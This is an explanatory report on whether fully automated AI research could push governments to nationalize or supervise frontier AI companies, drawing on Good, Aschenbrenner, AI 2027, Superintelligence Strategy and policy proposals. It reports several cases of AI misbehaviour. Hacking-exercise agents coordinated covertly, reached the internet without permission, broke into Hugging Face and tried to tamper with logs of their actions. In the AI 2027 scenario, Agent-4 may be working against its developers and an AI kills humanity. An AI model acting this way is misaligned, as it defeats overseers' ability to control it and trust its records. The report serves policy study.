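# Automated AI research as a trigger for government control

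## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Automated AI research is AI research done by AI systems. Some forecasters argue that once AI systems do all of this research, about a year of it could produce systems so powerful that governments would feel compelled to take control of them or of the companies that build them. These companies, called frontier developers, train systems at or near the highest capability yet reached.

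The forecast comes true only if four things happen. AI systems have to take over AI research. Progress then has to speed up enough for a single year to matter. Governments have to learn of the speedup, and they have to respond by taking control rather than waiting, bargaining with the companies or doing nothing. Because all four steps are needed, someone who gives each a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, should give the forecast about a 24% chance.

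AI may never take over research completely. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, describes two ways in which people could stay indispensable. AI systems might write the code and run the experiments but fail to devise whole research programmes or operate data centres, so that the unautomated work sets the overall pace. This is an example of Amdahl's law in computer science, by which speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. Alternatively, each round of automation might uncover new kinds of work that only people can do.

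Full automation of AI research might not lead to a year of dramatic progress. In the workshop report's "fizzle" model, AI systems do more and more of the research, but each round of work yields too little to drive the next improvement, and capabilities level off early. Participants also disagreed about how far skill at AI research carries over to biology, manufacturing or persuasion. In fields where even the best experts have to run one real-world trial after another, there could be a delay between automating AI research and seeing its effects.

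Governments might miss all this because developers commonly use a new system inside the company before they release it (internal deployment). Toner and colleagues warn that an enormous acceleration could take place during this stage in secret, with few outward signs until the resulting systems start to operate outside the company. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic as well as independent academics, raise the same worry in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Even a fully informed government may hold back. Chan and colleagues favour more oversight, but they list delayed progress among its drawbacks, along with the risk that a badly designed rule would let a government slow every company except one it favours.

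### How a frontier model is made

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making better AI systems. It starts with an idea, such as a change to the way a model learns. Engineers write code to implement it and collect or generate the data it needs. They then run experiments, often on small models because a full-sized test costs too much. The ideas that do well in these experiments go into a training run, in which thousands of chips adjust the model's internal numbers. This can now take three months or more. Staff then test the finished model for ability and for dangerous behaviour. All of this uses compute, the computing hardware and running time needed to train systems, run experiments and operate the finished models.

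AI systems can already do much of this. Chan and colleagues report that they write most of the code at the leading companies. Toner and colleagues cite an employee who said he used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for future models, far more than he could have built himself. Language models also filter training data and grade answers on a very large scale, work that once needed human judgement. AI systems can also look after training runs, which are mostly machine time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes an upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude, the company's AI system, traced the fault to a single debugging flag in about two hours, which would have taken an engineer two to three days.

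Anthropic reports that Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but has large gaps in judgement about goals, including choosing what to work on. It regards those gaps as what separates present systems from one that could design its successor. How much they matter depends on how AI progress comes about. Anthropic thinks that ideas that change the field arrive years apart, and that most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and trying again, which Claude does well. Anthropic is describing its own product from its own records, and outsiders have had little chance to check these claims.

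"Automated" covers very different arrangements. Toner and colleagues apply it to any use of AI that accelerates AI R&D, which would include a researcher using a coding assistant. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) explains a finer scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the system does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic placed 26% of its AI R&D at AL4 in August 2026, and none at AL5. A system at AL5 would find the problem, decide what to do about it, build and test the solution, and put it to use without a person.

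"Fully automated" means that no step needs a human. Even AL5 on some tasks falls short of this, because a company could hand over debugging completely and still rely on people to set its research direction. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes of "no-human-involved AI R&D" and offers a practical test of whether a system could plausibly build its own successor without help.

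### Good's argument and the feedback loop

The statistician I. J. Good set out the underlying argument in the mid-1960s. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far outdoes even the cleverest human at every kind of intellectual work. Because designing machines is intellectual work, such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

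The writer Vernor Vinge quotes the passage in *Technological Singularity*, along with Good's forecast that such a machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century. The forecast was wrong, but the argument does not depend on the date. The argument is weakest in claiming that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. A better designer builds a better machine, but the next improvement may be harder to find than the last, and if the difficulty rises faster than the designers improve, the process slows.

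The current version of the argument makes a weaker assumption, requiring only systems that are good at AI R&D rather than a machine that surpasses people at everything. Chan and colleagues argue that this work may be automated before most other jobs because it is mainly digital, it offers many clear measures of success, and AI companies hold unmatched data on how their own staff do it.

Recursive self-improvement is the process Good described, in which an AI system builds a more capable successor, which does the same in turn. Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, explains in the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026) that a recursive procedure uses its own output as its next input, as when someone traces their ancestors by asking who their parents are, then who their parents' parents are. He adds that developers might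 also let each new system refine what counts as "better", so later generations could differ greatly from the early ones.

An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. It is easy to confuse with recursive self-improvement because people usually mention the two together, but recursive self-improvement can happen without an explosion. If each generation of AI improves on its predecessor by less than the one before did, the process is still recursive, but it peters out.

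AI progress could accelerate through a feedback loop in which better AI systems enlarge the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better systems. Better systems enlarge the workforce because a developer can run many copies, which work faster and make better decisions than earlier systems did. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single frontier developer, which employs thousands of people, has enough compute to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level systems need about as much compute as present ones. Progress would not grow in proportion to the workforce, because the researchers would duplicate one another's work and wait for the same chips. Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to research effort, a measure that compares the growth of automated labour with the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

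The loop can run through software or hardware, and software is much quicker. If an AI system finds a way to run itself on half the computing power, the developer can install the change almost at once and run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. If it instead designs a chip that is twice as good, a factory has to make the chip, and builders have to put up data centres and connect them to power, which typically takes years. Most of the debate therefore concerns a software-driven intelligence explosion, which would come from better algorithms, data and code alone. Software progress can still be delayed, because a new model may need months of training before it can do research. Developers can shorten the wait by improving an existing model after its main training run.

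### Three readings of "a year"

Disputes about what a year of AI research could do often turn on which year the speaker means.

The year can mean the calendar year after full automation, counted from the day when no step needs a human. Estimates of how much progress would fit into it vary widely. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites interviews with AI researchers who expect the pace of progress to increase by a factor of two to 20, and also the researcher Tom Davidson's view that capabilities could leap a thousand-fold in a single year. The first figure describes speed and the second describes capability, so they are hard to compare. Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, if historical returns to research effort persisted and no other bottleneck emerged. In their calculation, the pace rises gradually from today's. Their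 doubling times imply that the first twelve months would hold only about seventeen months' worth of software progress at today's pace, and that the steepest increase would come afterwards.

"A year" can also mean the amount of progress made in a year at today's pace, even if that progress takes more or less than a year. At ten times the present speed, it would take about five weeks. Anthropic illustrates the amount with the software tasks that its models could complete in about half of attempts. In early 2025, the models could complete tasks that take a person about an hour and a half at this rate, and a year later they could complete tasks that take 12 hours.

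The speaker may instead mean a year of today's partial automation, in which AI systems write code and run experiments while people choose the problems and judge the results. Anthropic expects this arrangement to continue for now, with compounding gains. The arrangement has already reached one limit, because Anthropic's engineers cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

A critic who points out that twelve months of heavy AI use inside the companies brought no state takeover is describing partial automation, which is little evidence against a forecast about full automation. An alarming estimate for the year after full automation gives no reason to expect anything by a particular date, because it leaves open when full automation will come. The choice of reading also changes how long officials would have to respond. A calendar year is enough time for hearings and perhaps a statute, but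 in five weeks officials could act only if the powers already existed.

### What counts as government control

"Control", like "year", is a loose term. Here it means any binding state power over AI development, so a company's voluntary promise does not count. These powers range from light to heavy, and other industries are subject to powers at every level.

| Level | What the state can do | Example from another industry |
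|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Require a company to disclose facts about its work | US banks must report cash deposits above $10,000 to the Treasury |
| Audit | Send people in to check | The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear power plants |
| Permission | Forbid an activity until an official approves it | A drug company may not sell a new medicine in the United States before the Food and Drug Administration approves it |
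| Direction | Tell a company what to do | In 2020 the US government used the Defense Production Act to make General Motors build ventilators |
| Ownership | Take the company over | The British government nationalized the bank Northern Rock in 2008 |

The ordering is this report's own, and real measures do not always fit it. For instance, an inspector with the power to halt work combines audit with direction. Chan and colleagues cite the nuclear regulator and the federal office that supervises national banks as models for placing outside auditors or supervisors inside AI companies.

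Nationalization, in which the state takes ownership of a company or takes over its management, is at the far end of the scale. Some writers instead expect "soft nationalization", in which a government gradually builds up control through contracts, security rules and regulation while the shareholders stay the same. A forecast that governments will "take control" is much easier to fulfil if control means reporting requirements than if it means ownership, and a forecaster who does not say which level they mean has not defined the last step of the chain.

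## The view that governments would be forced to take control

People who hold this view argue that no state will leave a technology in private hands once the state's survival seems to depend on it, and that automated AI research could bring AI to that point faster than ordinary politics can respond. Few of them expect governments to foresee this. Proponents disagree about what form control would take and whether the companies' own government or a rival would move first.

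### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the best-known early statement of this view in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay series published in June 2024. He had worked at OpenAI on how to control AI systems smarter than people. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, OpenAI fired him that April, and he launched an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI) alongside the essays. AGI usually means AI that can do knowledge work at or above the human level. The fund gave him a financial interest in the technology he was forecasting.

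Aschenbrenner first argues that automating AI research would speed it up. In the essay *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he estimates that the chips available by 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. A leading AI company had a few hundred at the time. The estimate assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens (short pieces of text) a minute and that the cost per token of running a frontier model stays roughly the same. Better algorithms had been reducing the computing needed for a given result about threefold each year. Ten years at that rate would reduce it by a factor of 100,000, and Aschenbrenner argues that automated researchers could achieve this in a year or less. He calls this conservative because it assumes that a million times more research effort would speed up progress only tenfold.

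The gap between a million and ten is Aschenbrenner's allowance for bottlenecks. He thinks the most serious one is the shared supply of compute, but argues that automated researchers would waste far fewer experiments. Colleagues at AI companies agreed with him that avoiding bugs and running only informative tests could cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. He also concedes that the last tenth of a researcher's job may be hard to automate, but expects this to cause a delay of only a couple of years. The objection he found most compelling came from a friend, James Bradbury, who asked why the tens of thousands of academics in the field do not contribute more to frontier models if extra researchers make such a difference. Aschenbrenner has no measurement of how much better automated researchers would use the compute, so the tenfold figure is a judgement. He finds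 it hard to believe that so many excellent researchers could not use it ten times better.

He makes his claim about government in *The Project*. He expects scientists, executives and officials to gradually become convinced that AGI is close, much as physicists came to believe in the atomic bomb. In his scenario, they are then alarmed by a frightening demonstration, such as a system that helps novices make bioweapons, or by the discovery of Chinese spies inside the companies. Congress appropriates trillions of dollars, the leading companies "voluntarily" merge their efforts, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. He expects the companies to work to the government's orders without the state literally owning them, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do for the US Department of Defense.

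Aschenbrenner predicts this, though he says he would normally oppose heavy government involvement in industry. He thinks officials will have no real alternative, for three reasons. First, a private company cannot withstand the full effort of Chinese intelligence without vetting, monitoring and physical protection that only the state can provide. Second, officials will not let a chief executive command something stronger than the armed forces. Third, an intelligence explosion would require decisions faster than regulators can make them. He imagines a team with ambiguous safety test results having to decide whether to delay the next training run by three months, just as reports arrive that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead with it.

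He expected the government to act before the intelligence explosion. He forecast a sombre mood in Washington around 2026 or 2027, a government project by 2027 or 2028, an intelligence explosion under way by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, by 2030. On this timetable, officials act because they expect a dramatic year of AI research, so he could be right about the government even if he is wrong about how fast that research goes. He admits that officials might instead realise what is happening only in the middle of the explosion, which he thinks would be far more chaotic.

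He compares the likely response to March 2020, when the United States went within weeks from ignoring Covid to shutting down and spending more than a tenth of its GDP. The comparison supports his claim that governments can respond late and still act on an enormous scale. But everyone could see the hospitals filling up, whereas a speedup inside an AI company may be visible to almost nobody outside it.

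Events since 2024 give mixed support to this view. That year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). In January 2025, however, the new administration revoked the executive order that required developers of the largest models to share safety test results, which Hastings-Woodhouse describes as the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier AI. By the autumn of 2026 the leading US companies were still private competitors, and no government project had absorbed them. The expected timing has also been questioned. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) objected that the case for AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner thought AI could match the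 best human researchers by the end of 2027, but Anthropic's figures for August 2026 show that none of its research was fully autonomous, so much would have to change in a little over a year.

### What officials do in *AI 2027*

Aschenbrenner says little about how a takeover would unfold. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) tell such a story month by month in *AI 2027*, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said they aimed for the most plausible story they could write at that level of detail, knowing that each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. When they published it, 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later, and they have since pushed some of those dates back further.

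The leading American company in the story is the fictional OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. China's government takes control first. In mid-2026 its leader, worried about falling behind, begins to nationalize the country's AI research, and over the following year the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent. At that point AI systems are still assistants that speed up algorithmic progress by about half. Meanwhile, the US Department of Defense expands its contracts with OpenBrain, but the department's procurement rules slow this down.

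AI 2027 describes a scenario in which a company called OpenBrain shows its new model, Agent-2, to the National Security Council, the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute in February 2027. OpenBrain's executives want to stay on good terms with the executive branch because only it could still stop them. Agent-2 has tripled the pace of the company's algorithmic progress, but officials are most interested in its hacking ability. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. Someone mentions nationalization, and a staffer drafts a memo with options ranging from business as usual to full nationalization. The President's advisers from the tech industry warn him that nationalization would ruin what he wants to protect, so he only adds security terms to OpenBrain's contract. Chinese spies then steal Agent-2, and the White House adds military and intelligence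 staff to the company's security team.

By May the President and his advisers agree that AGI is probably imminent, but they disagree about what that implies. They require security clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models. OpenBrain had promised to share models with Britain before deployment, but it defines deployment as release outside the company, so Britain learns nothing. In June OpenBrain is making about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every month. In July rival American companies ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but by then OpenBrain has the President's support.

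The speedup becomes impossible to ignore in August. Officials wiretap OpenBrain's employees and tighten export controls on chips. They also prepare to use the Defense Production Act, the law used in 2020 to order General Motors to make ventilators, to take data centres from the trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain. The Pentagon draws up plans for attacks on Chinese data centres. A much smaller group considers what to do if an AI system goes rogue, and agrees with OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system.

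In October a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* an internal memo in which OpenBrain's researchers warn that their newest system, Agent-4, may be working against them. Congress issues subpoenas and foreign leaders demand a pause. Eight months after the first briefing, the leak finally prompts the White House to use its contract with OpenBrain to set up an Oversight Committee, through which officials and executives jointly manage the company. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive, but backs off after employees protest.

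*AI 2027* then splits into two endings. In the race ending, development continues and the AI eventually kills everyone with a bioweapon. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes six to four to slow down and reassess. The President then uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. The leaders of those companies accept this in return for concessions, including a role in the project. The enlarged committee has five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the President, and it must approve any change to the document that sets out how the AI should behave. Talks with China in December produce no deal. The committee ends up with a superintelligence that is loyal to it, which gives it power over the rest of humanity.

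In AI 2027, the US government shares control of OpenBrain through a committee before the endings diverge. Whether people survive depends on how the committee uses that control, and several of its members want to race. The scenario therefore gives little reason to think that government control would make AI safe.

Kokotajlo's team does not recommend either ending. In July 2026 it published its own proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that AI companies should be open about everything except their model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so that outsiders could check their work. Rodriguez and Cox say Vice President JD Vance is among the millions who have read the original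 scenario. In 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vance whether the US government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too.

### Control from abroad

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that if one country automated its AI research, rival governments would intervene for their own reasons. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They imagine an AI system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, and then 10,000 copies of it. Even if all that labour made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

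A rival state would have reason to fear a project to automate AI research. The developers could lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and possibly give their government weapons that made its rivals' nuclear deterrents useless. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a threatened state would sabotage the project before it was finished. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the AI superpowers' position.

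Sabotage could escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying on the developer's messages and devices. It could then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often, which would be hard to tell apart from bad luck in a training run. Next it would launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Burying the data centre would not solve the problem, because an underground site could take three to five times as long to build and spies could still get inside.

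The same reasoning leads Hendrycks and colleagues to oppose the project that Aschenbrenner thinks is unavoidable. They argue that satellites would spot a desert compound full of AI chips, and that many of the top researchers it needed would be Chinese citizens. They expect that China would see the project as a bid for permanent dominance and respond before it succeeded. They prefer a stalemate in which each side deters the other by threatening sabotage, and can use that threat to demand inspections of the other's data centres. A frontier developer could then face audits by a foreign power, whatever its own government wanted.

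Hendrycks and colleagues' argument assumes that a rival can detect a dangerous project and stop it, and both assumptions are doubtful. They acknowledge that states would have to agree on thresholds for escalation and monitor each other's projects, and they class these among problems with no clean solution. An intelligence explosion driven by software might show few outward signs. In *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks on DeepCent do little damage because China has already moved much of its compute to a site cut off from outside networks. Deterrence is weak if hardening works that well, but if it does not, as Hendrycks and colleagues argue, a government that takes over its own AI industry merely gives its rivals a larger target.

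### Soft nationalization

Those who expect soft nationalization accept that national security will lead the US government to intervene, but they think officials will use only as many of their powers as each new concern seems to require. After enough of these interventions, it becomes hard to say whether the industry is regulated or nationalized.

The powers vary widely in strength. A government could start by awarding contracts, requiring reports on large training runs or stationing a permanent liaison inside each company. It could later require prior approval for large training runs, or restrict who may buy access to the most capable models. After that, it could take seats on the board or choose the executives, as federal regulators did with the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. It could also set up a joint committee of officials and managers, as the United States did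 with the War Industries Board in the First World War. Full ownership would be the last step, and a government might never take it.

Proponents of this forecast think a new Manhattan Project is unrealistic for several reasons. More than $1 trillion of private money had gone into the industry by 2024, and tens of thousands of people worked in it. Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, and their AI laboratories were so integrated with their other businesses that a government could hardly seize the laboratories without wrecking those businesses. Shareholders would fight a seizure in court and in Congress. American policymakers also tend to believe that competition produced the country's lead, so they would see merging the competitors as a threat to it. If less intrusive powers would meet the government's security needs, it would have no reason to take on the expense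 of a takeover.

Some expect government control to begin even more quietly, in a way that a search for new statutes would miss. Officials from an intelligence or defence agency could visit each company and ask to follow its progress, without a formal order. The companies would probably agree, because existing laws on exporting military technology are broad enough to make refusal risky.

Like proponents of the gradual view, Aschenbrenner doesn't think literal government ownership is the most likely outcome. He differs mainly in expecting one combined national effort, while they expect several companies to continue separately under increasingly tight supervision. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the arrangement in their slowdown ending "soft nationalization", but it is much closer to Aschenbrenner's picture, because the President closes five companies' AGI projects and concentrates the compute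 in a sixth.

The Defense Production Act might allow something similar in reality. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that the Act lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts that national defence requires, and lets the President control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities. A government could in effect ban frontier training everywhere else by claiming most of the advanced chips for its own project, without owning any companies. She adds that this rests on a literal reading of the law, and that experts dispute whether it would work without support from Congress or the courts.

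The gradual forecast fits the way the US government usually behaves, but officials can tighten supervision step by step only if each step has a few months to take effect before the next shock. In *AI 2027*, officials follow roughly this approach, and the new security terms arrive too late to stop the theft of Agent-2. An intelligence explosion would leave them even less time and might push them into a sudden, much cruder intervention.

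### The atomic precedent

Nearly everyone in this debate cites the atomic bomb, the clearest case of a state taking almost complete control of a new technology. The US government did so in two stages, with different reasons for each.

The Manhattan Project began slowly. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939 to warn him about a possible atomic bomb, but Aschenbrenner notes that the physicist Enrico Fermi at first received only $6,000 for his research, after months of waiting. The full effort began in December 1941, months after the British had concluded that a bomb was feasible. Hendrycks and colleagues put the project's cost at 0.4% of US GDP. Officials acted before anyone had built a bomb, which supports the claim that belief alone can be enough to make a government act, but they did so in the month the United States entered the Second World War.

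Peacetime government control of nuclear technology came after Hiroshima had shown what it could do. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave the government ownership of all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and nearly all the plants that produced it. The act also barred private patents on atomic weapons and made information about weapons and the production of fissionable material secret by default, even if a private citizen had worked it out alone. These controls went further than any the more cautious forecasters expect for AI.

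Even so, companies and universities did much of the nuclear work. General Electric ran the government's plutonium plants at Hanford, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own nuclear reactors under licence, and ten years later it allowed them to own the fuel, but the government kept control of weapons. Aschenbrenner expects AI to follow the same path, with military uses reserved for the government and civilian uses open to business once the danger has passed. He concedes that his project would be far more private than any earlier programme for weapons of mass destruction, since no company has ever been allowed to hold a finished nuclear weapon.

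The most important difference is that in 1946 the government was keeping an industry it had built with public money, and there were almost no private owners to resist. AI companies belong to their investors, including pension funds and other large shareholders, and a government that took them over would have to compensate those owners or defeat them in court.

Commercial use makes a takeover harder still. Nuclear reactors supplied no electricity to customers in 1946, so a state monopoly on them interrupted nobody's business. AI companies sell the public the same models they use for their own research, or closely related ones. A government could try to nationalize only the most capable systems and leave the rest on sale, but it would have to decide which systems to take and revise that decision every time the technology improved.

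Secrecy would be difficult too. Enriching uranium takes enormous plants, and stealing uranium leaves its owner with less of it. A trained model is a file of a few terabytes, and Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine thieves copying one in under two hours. Many of the ideas behind these models are simple enough to pass on in conversation. The United States ran into the limits of atomic secrecy in 1979, when it sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. AI research has been much more open than bomb research ever was.

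Chips are the best counterpart to uranium. They are physical objects, few companies can make the most advanced ones, and large data centres are hard to hide, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track chips as they track enriched uranium. But a software-driven intelligence explosion would weaken this form of control, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to reach a given ability. The atomic precedent makes it plausible that a frightened government would try to take control of AI, but it gives much less reason to think that owning the laboratories would stop the technology from spreading beyond them.

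### Public ownership without an intelligence explosion

Some people want the state to take over AI whether or not AI research is ever automated. The journalist Spencer Ackerman makes the most confrontational case in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), calling on the American left to seize the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. He sees this as a matter of sovereignty, arguing that the public should not have to trust a few very rich men with a technology that threatens jobs and freedom and is becoming embedded in the security state. He also attacks a draft bill backed by Anthropic. By his account, it would let regulators block a model only if the model risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion of damage.

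Ackerman's argument does not depend on the forecasts of superintelligence being right. He quotes AI researchers who fear human extinction, but he also suspects that such warnings help inflate share prices, and says outsiders cannot tell whether the companies are building something lethal or committing fraud. He sees either possibility as a reason to take them over.

Ackerman proposes to use the Defense Production Act, but the powers Hastings-Woodhouse describes, to compel contracts and direct supplies, do not include transferring a company without payment. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution also requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property. France paid large sums to the owners of the companies it nationalized in the 1980s, the model Ackerman wants to avoid.

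The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have argued for a gentler alternative they call public AI, in which public institutions build and run models in the interests of citizens. That could give people an alternative to the large companies without taking anything from shareholders. Arguments about jobs, democracy and private power could also lead to public ownership through an ordinary election, long before AI systems did all of their own research. If the US government did nationalize an AI company, its stated reasons would matter as much as the nationalization in judging whether the forecast had come true.

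## The view that governments need powers over automated AI research before it speeds up

Aschenbrenner predicts that governments will take control of AI in a hurry. To avoid that rush, many people who also expect AI research to speed up want lawmakers to create powers over automated AI research now. Officials would use those powers only if the evidence called for it.

Chan and colleagues start from the slowness of lawmaking. In December 2025, New York enacted the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to report on safety, but the law takes effect in January 2027. If AI research ran at ten times its present pace, it would make about a decade of progress at today's rate between those dates. Chan and colleagues conclude that governments must prepare in advance and put their preparations into effect as evidence about benefits and risks comes in. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,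 makes the same point in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the wise, tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

This position has broad support inside the industry. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, which OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed. They wrote that AI progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development across all the leading developers. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is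 unlikely could still sign, because the tools would have little downside if nobody ever needed them.

Someone would still have to decide when to use these powers. The steepest acceleration in Chan and colleagues' calculation comes only after the first year, so an official who watched only the speed of progress might see little cause for alarm until shortly before it. Officials would also need to know how much of the research AI systems were doing, which outsiders cannot tell from the products.

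### Visibility, constraint and adaptation

The paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They put visibility into automated AI research first because the companies hold most of the evidence. They suggest that governments require developers to report a standard set of figures to officials and outside auditors.

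Some of these figures would help predict whether an intelligence explosion is possible. Companies would report how far shortages of compute and data hold back their research, and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. The division matters because a developer that depends mainly on experiments would gain less from a million extra researchers, who would have to share the same chips. Other figures, such as the share of research contributions that come from AI systems and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient, would show whether an explosion had begun. Companies would also explain how they decide to give an AI system a larger role in their research, who oversees it, and what has gone wrong.

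Besides requiring paperwork, a government could have independent evaluators test AI systems before companies deploy them internally, or place auditors permanently inside the companies. Chan and colleagues think these stronger requirements make the most sense for companies at the frontier of AI R&D ability, or above a set level of it, but they don't specify the level.

Their second priority is to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion. A government could let a developer continue only if it had adequate safety measures, or limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period. It could also work with data centre operators on ways to pause particular AI research jobs. An operator might then stop a company's automated researchers without shutting down the whole data centre or interrupting the company's services to customers.

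Governments could also require developers to run some tests on networks with no outside connection. An incident in July 2026 showed why this might be necessary. OpenAI had assigned hacking exercises to about 1,200 of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, and the agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another. Instead, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

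Chan and colleagues also suggest steering research toward safety or neglected diseases through tax incentives, prizes, grants of compute and promises to buy a product once someone has invented it. To reduce the risk of war, they suggest that countries share incident reports, develop ways to verify agreements and run war games. They also want each country to clarify whether and how it would deter another from scaling up automated AI research. The standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, in which rivals threaten to sabotage each other's projects, would be more dangerous if nobody knew what would provoke sabotage.

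The third priority is adaptation. Ministries could use AI to speed up their own work and write emergency plans for mass unemployment, an international crisis or a loss of control over AI systems. They could also pay for better defences against engineered diseases. Chan and colleagues single out biology because, even if AI sped up the design of a virus and its vaccine equally, the virus would spread by itself, while people would have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each patient.

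Chan and colleagues warn that a government might slow every company except a favourite, as part of a wider worry about abuse. Automating the state's work could reduce the number of people whose cooperation a leader needs to seize or keep power. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest buying AI tools that help the branches of government check one another, publishing information about the AI systems officials use, and requiring AI systems to obey the law. Citizens would need access to AI good enough to detect and contest unlawful uses.

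Chan and colleagues offer a list of options more than a plan. They ask policymakers to "consider" nearly every measure, and they do not name the official who would activate a constraint or the numerical threshold that would justify it. The FRONTIER Act, proposed in the US Congress, would create an emergency shutdown authority, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #179 Part 2*, but its enforcement would depend on a single Commerce Department official, who might not want to act.

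The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has a more specific proposal. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that governments first specify the level at which automated research would pose severe risks. If a company crossed that level, the government would give it incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research. The company could use those resources to make further automation safer or to spread the benefits of the AI it already had.

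Fist and colleagues are not sure that pacing would do more good than harm. They recommend only preparations that would be cheap or useful even if automated research proved disappointing, and that would not concentrate power in a few companies or put the more cautious ones at a disadvantage. They also fear that if AI disrupted people's lives and the government had no better tools, a political backlash could lead to crude measures such as broad bans on new data centres. Modest powers created early could therefore make heavy-handed control less likely later, but they would also be available to a government that wanted to abuse them.

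### Amodei's speed limit

Anthropic used to ask mainly for transparency laws, because it thought the risks were too unclear for precise rules. Dario Amodei changed his position in 2026 after the company's Claude Mythos Preview model upset the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the framework that Anthropic published with his June essay. Outside experts would test the most capable models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that accelerates the other three. A federal agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei compared the models to aircraft, which have to pass inspection before they enter service.

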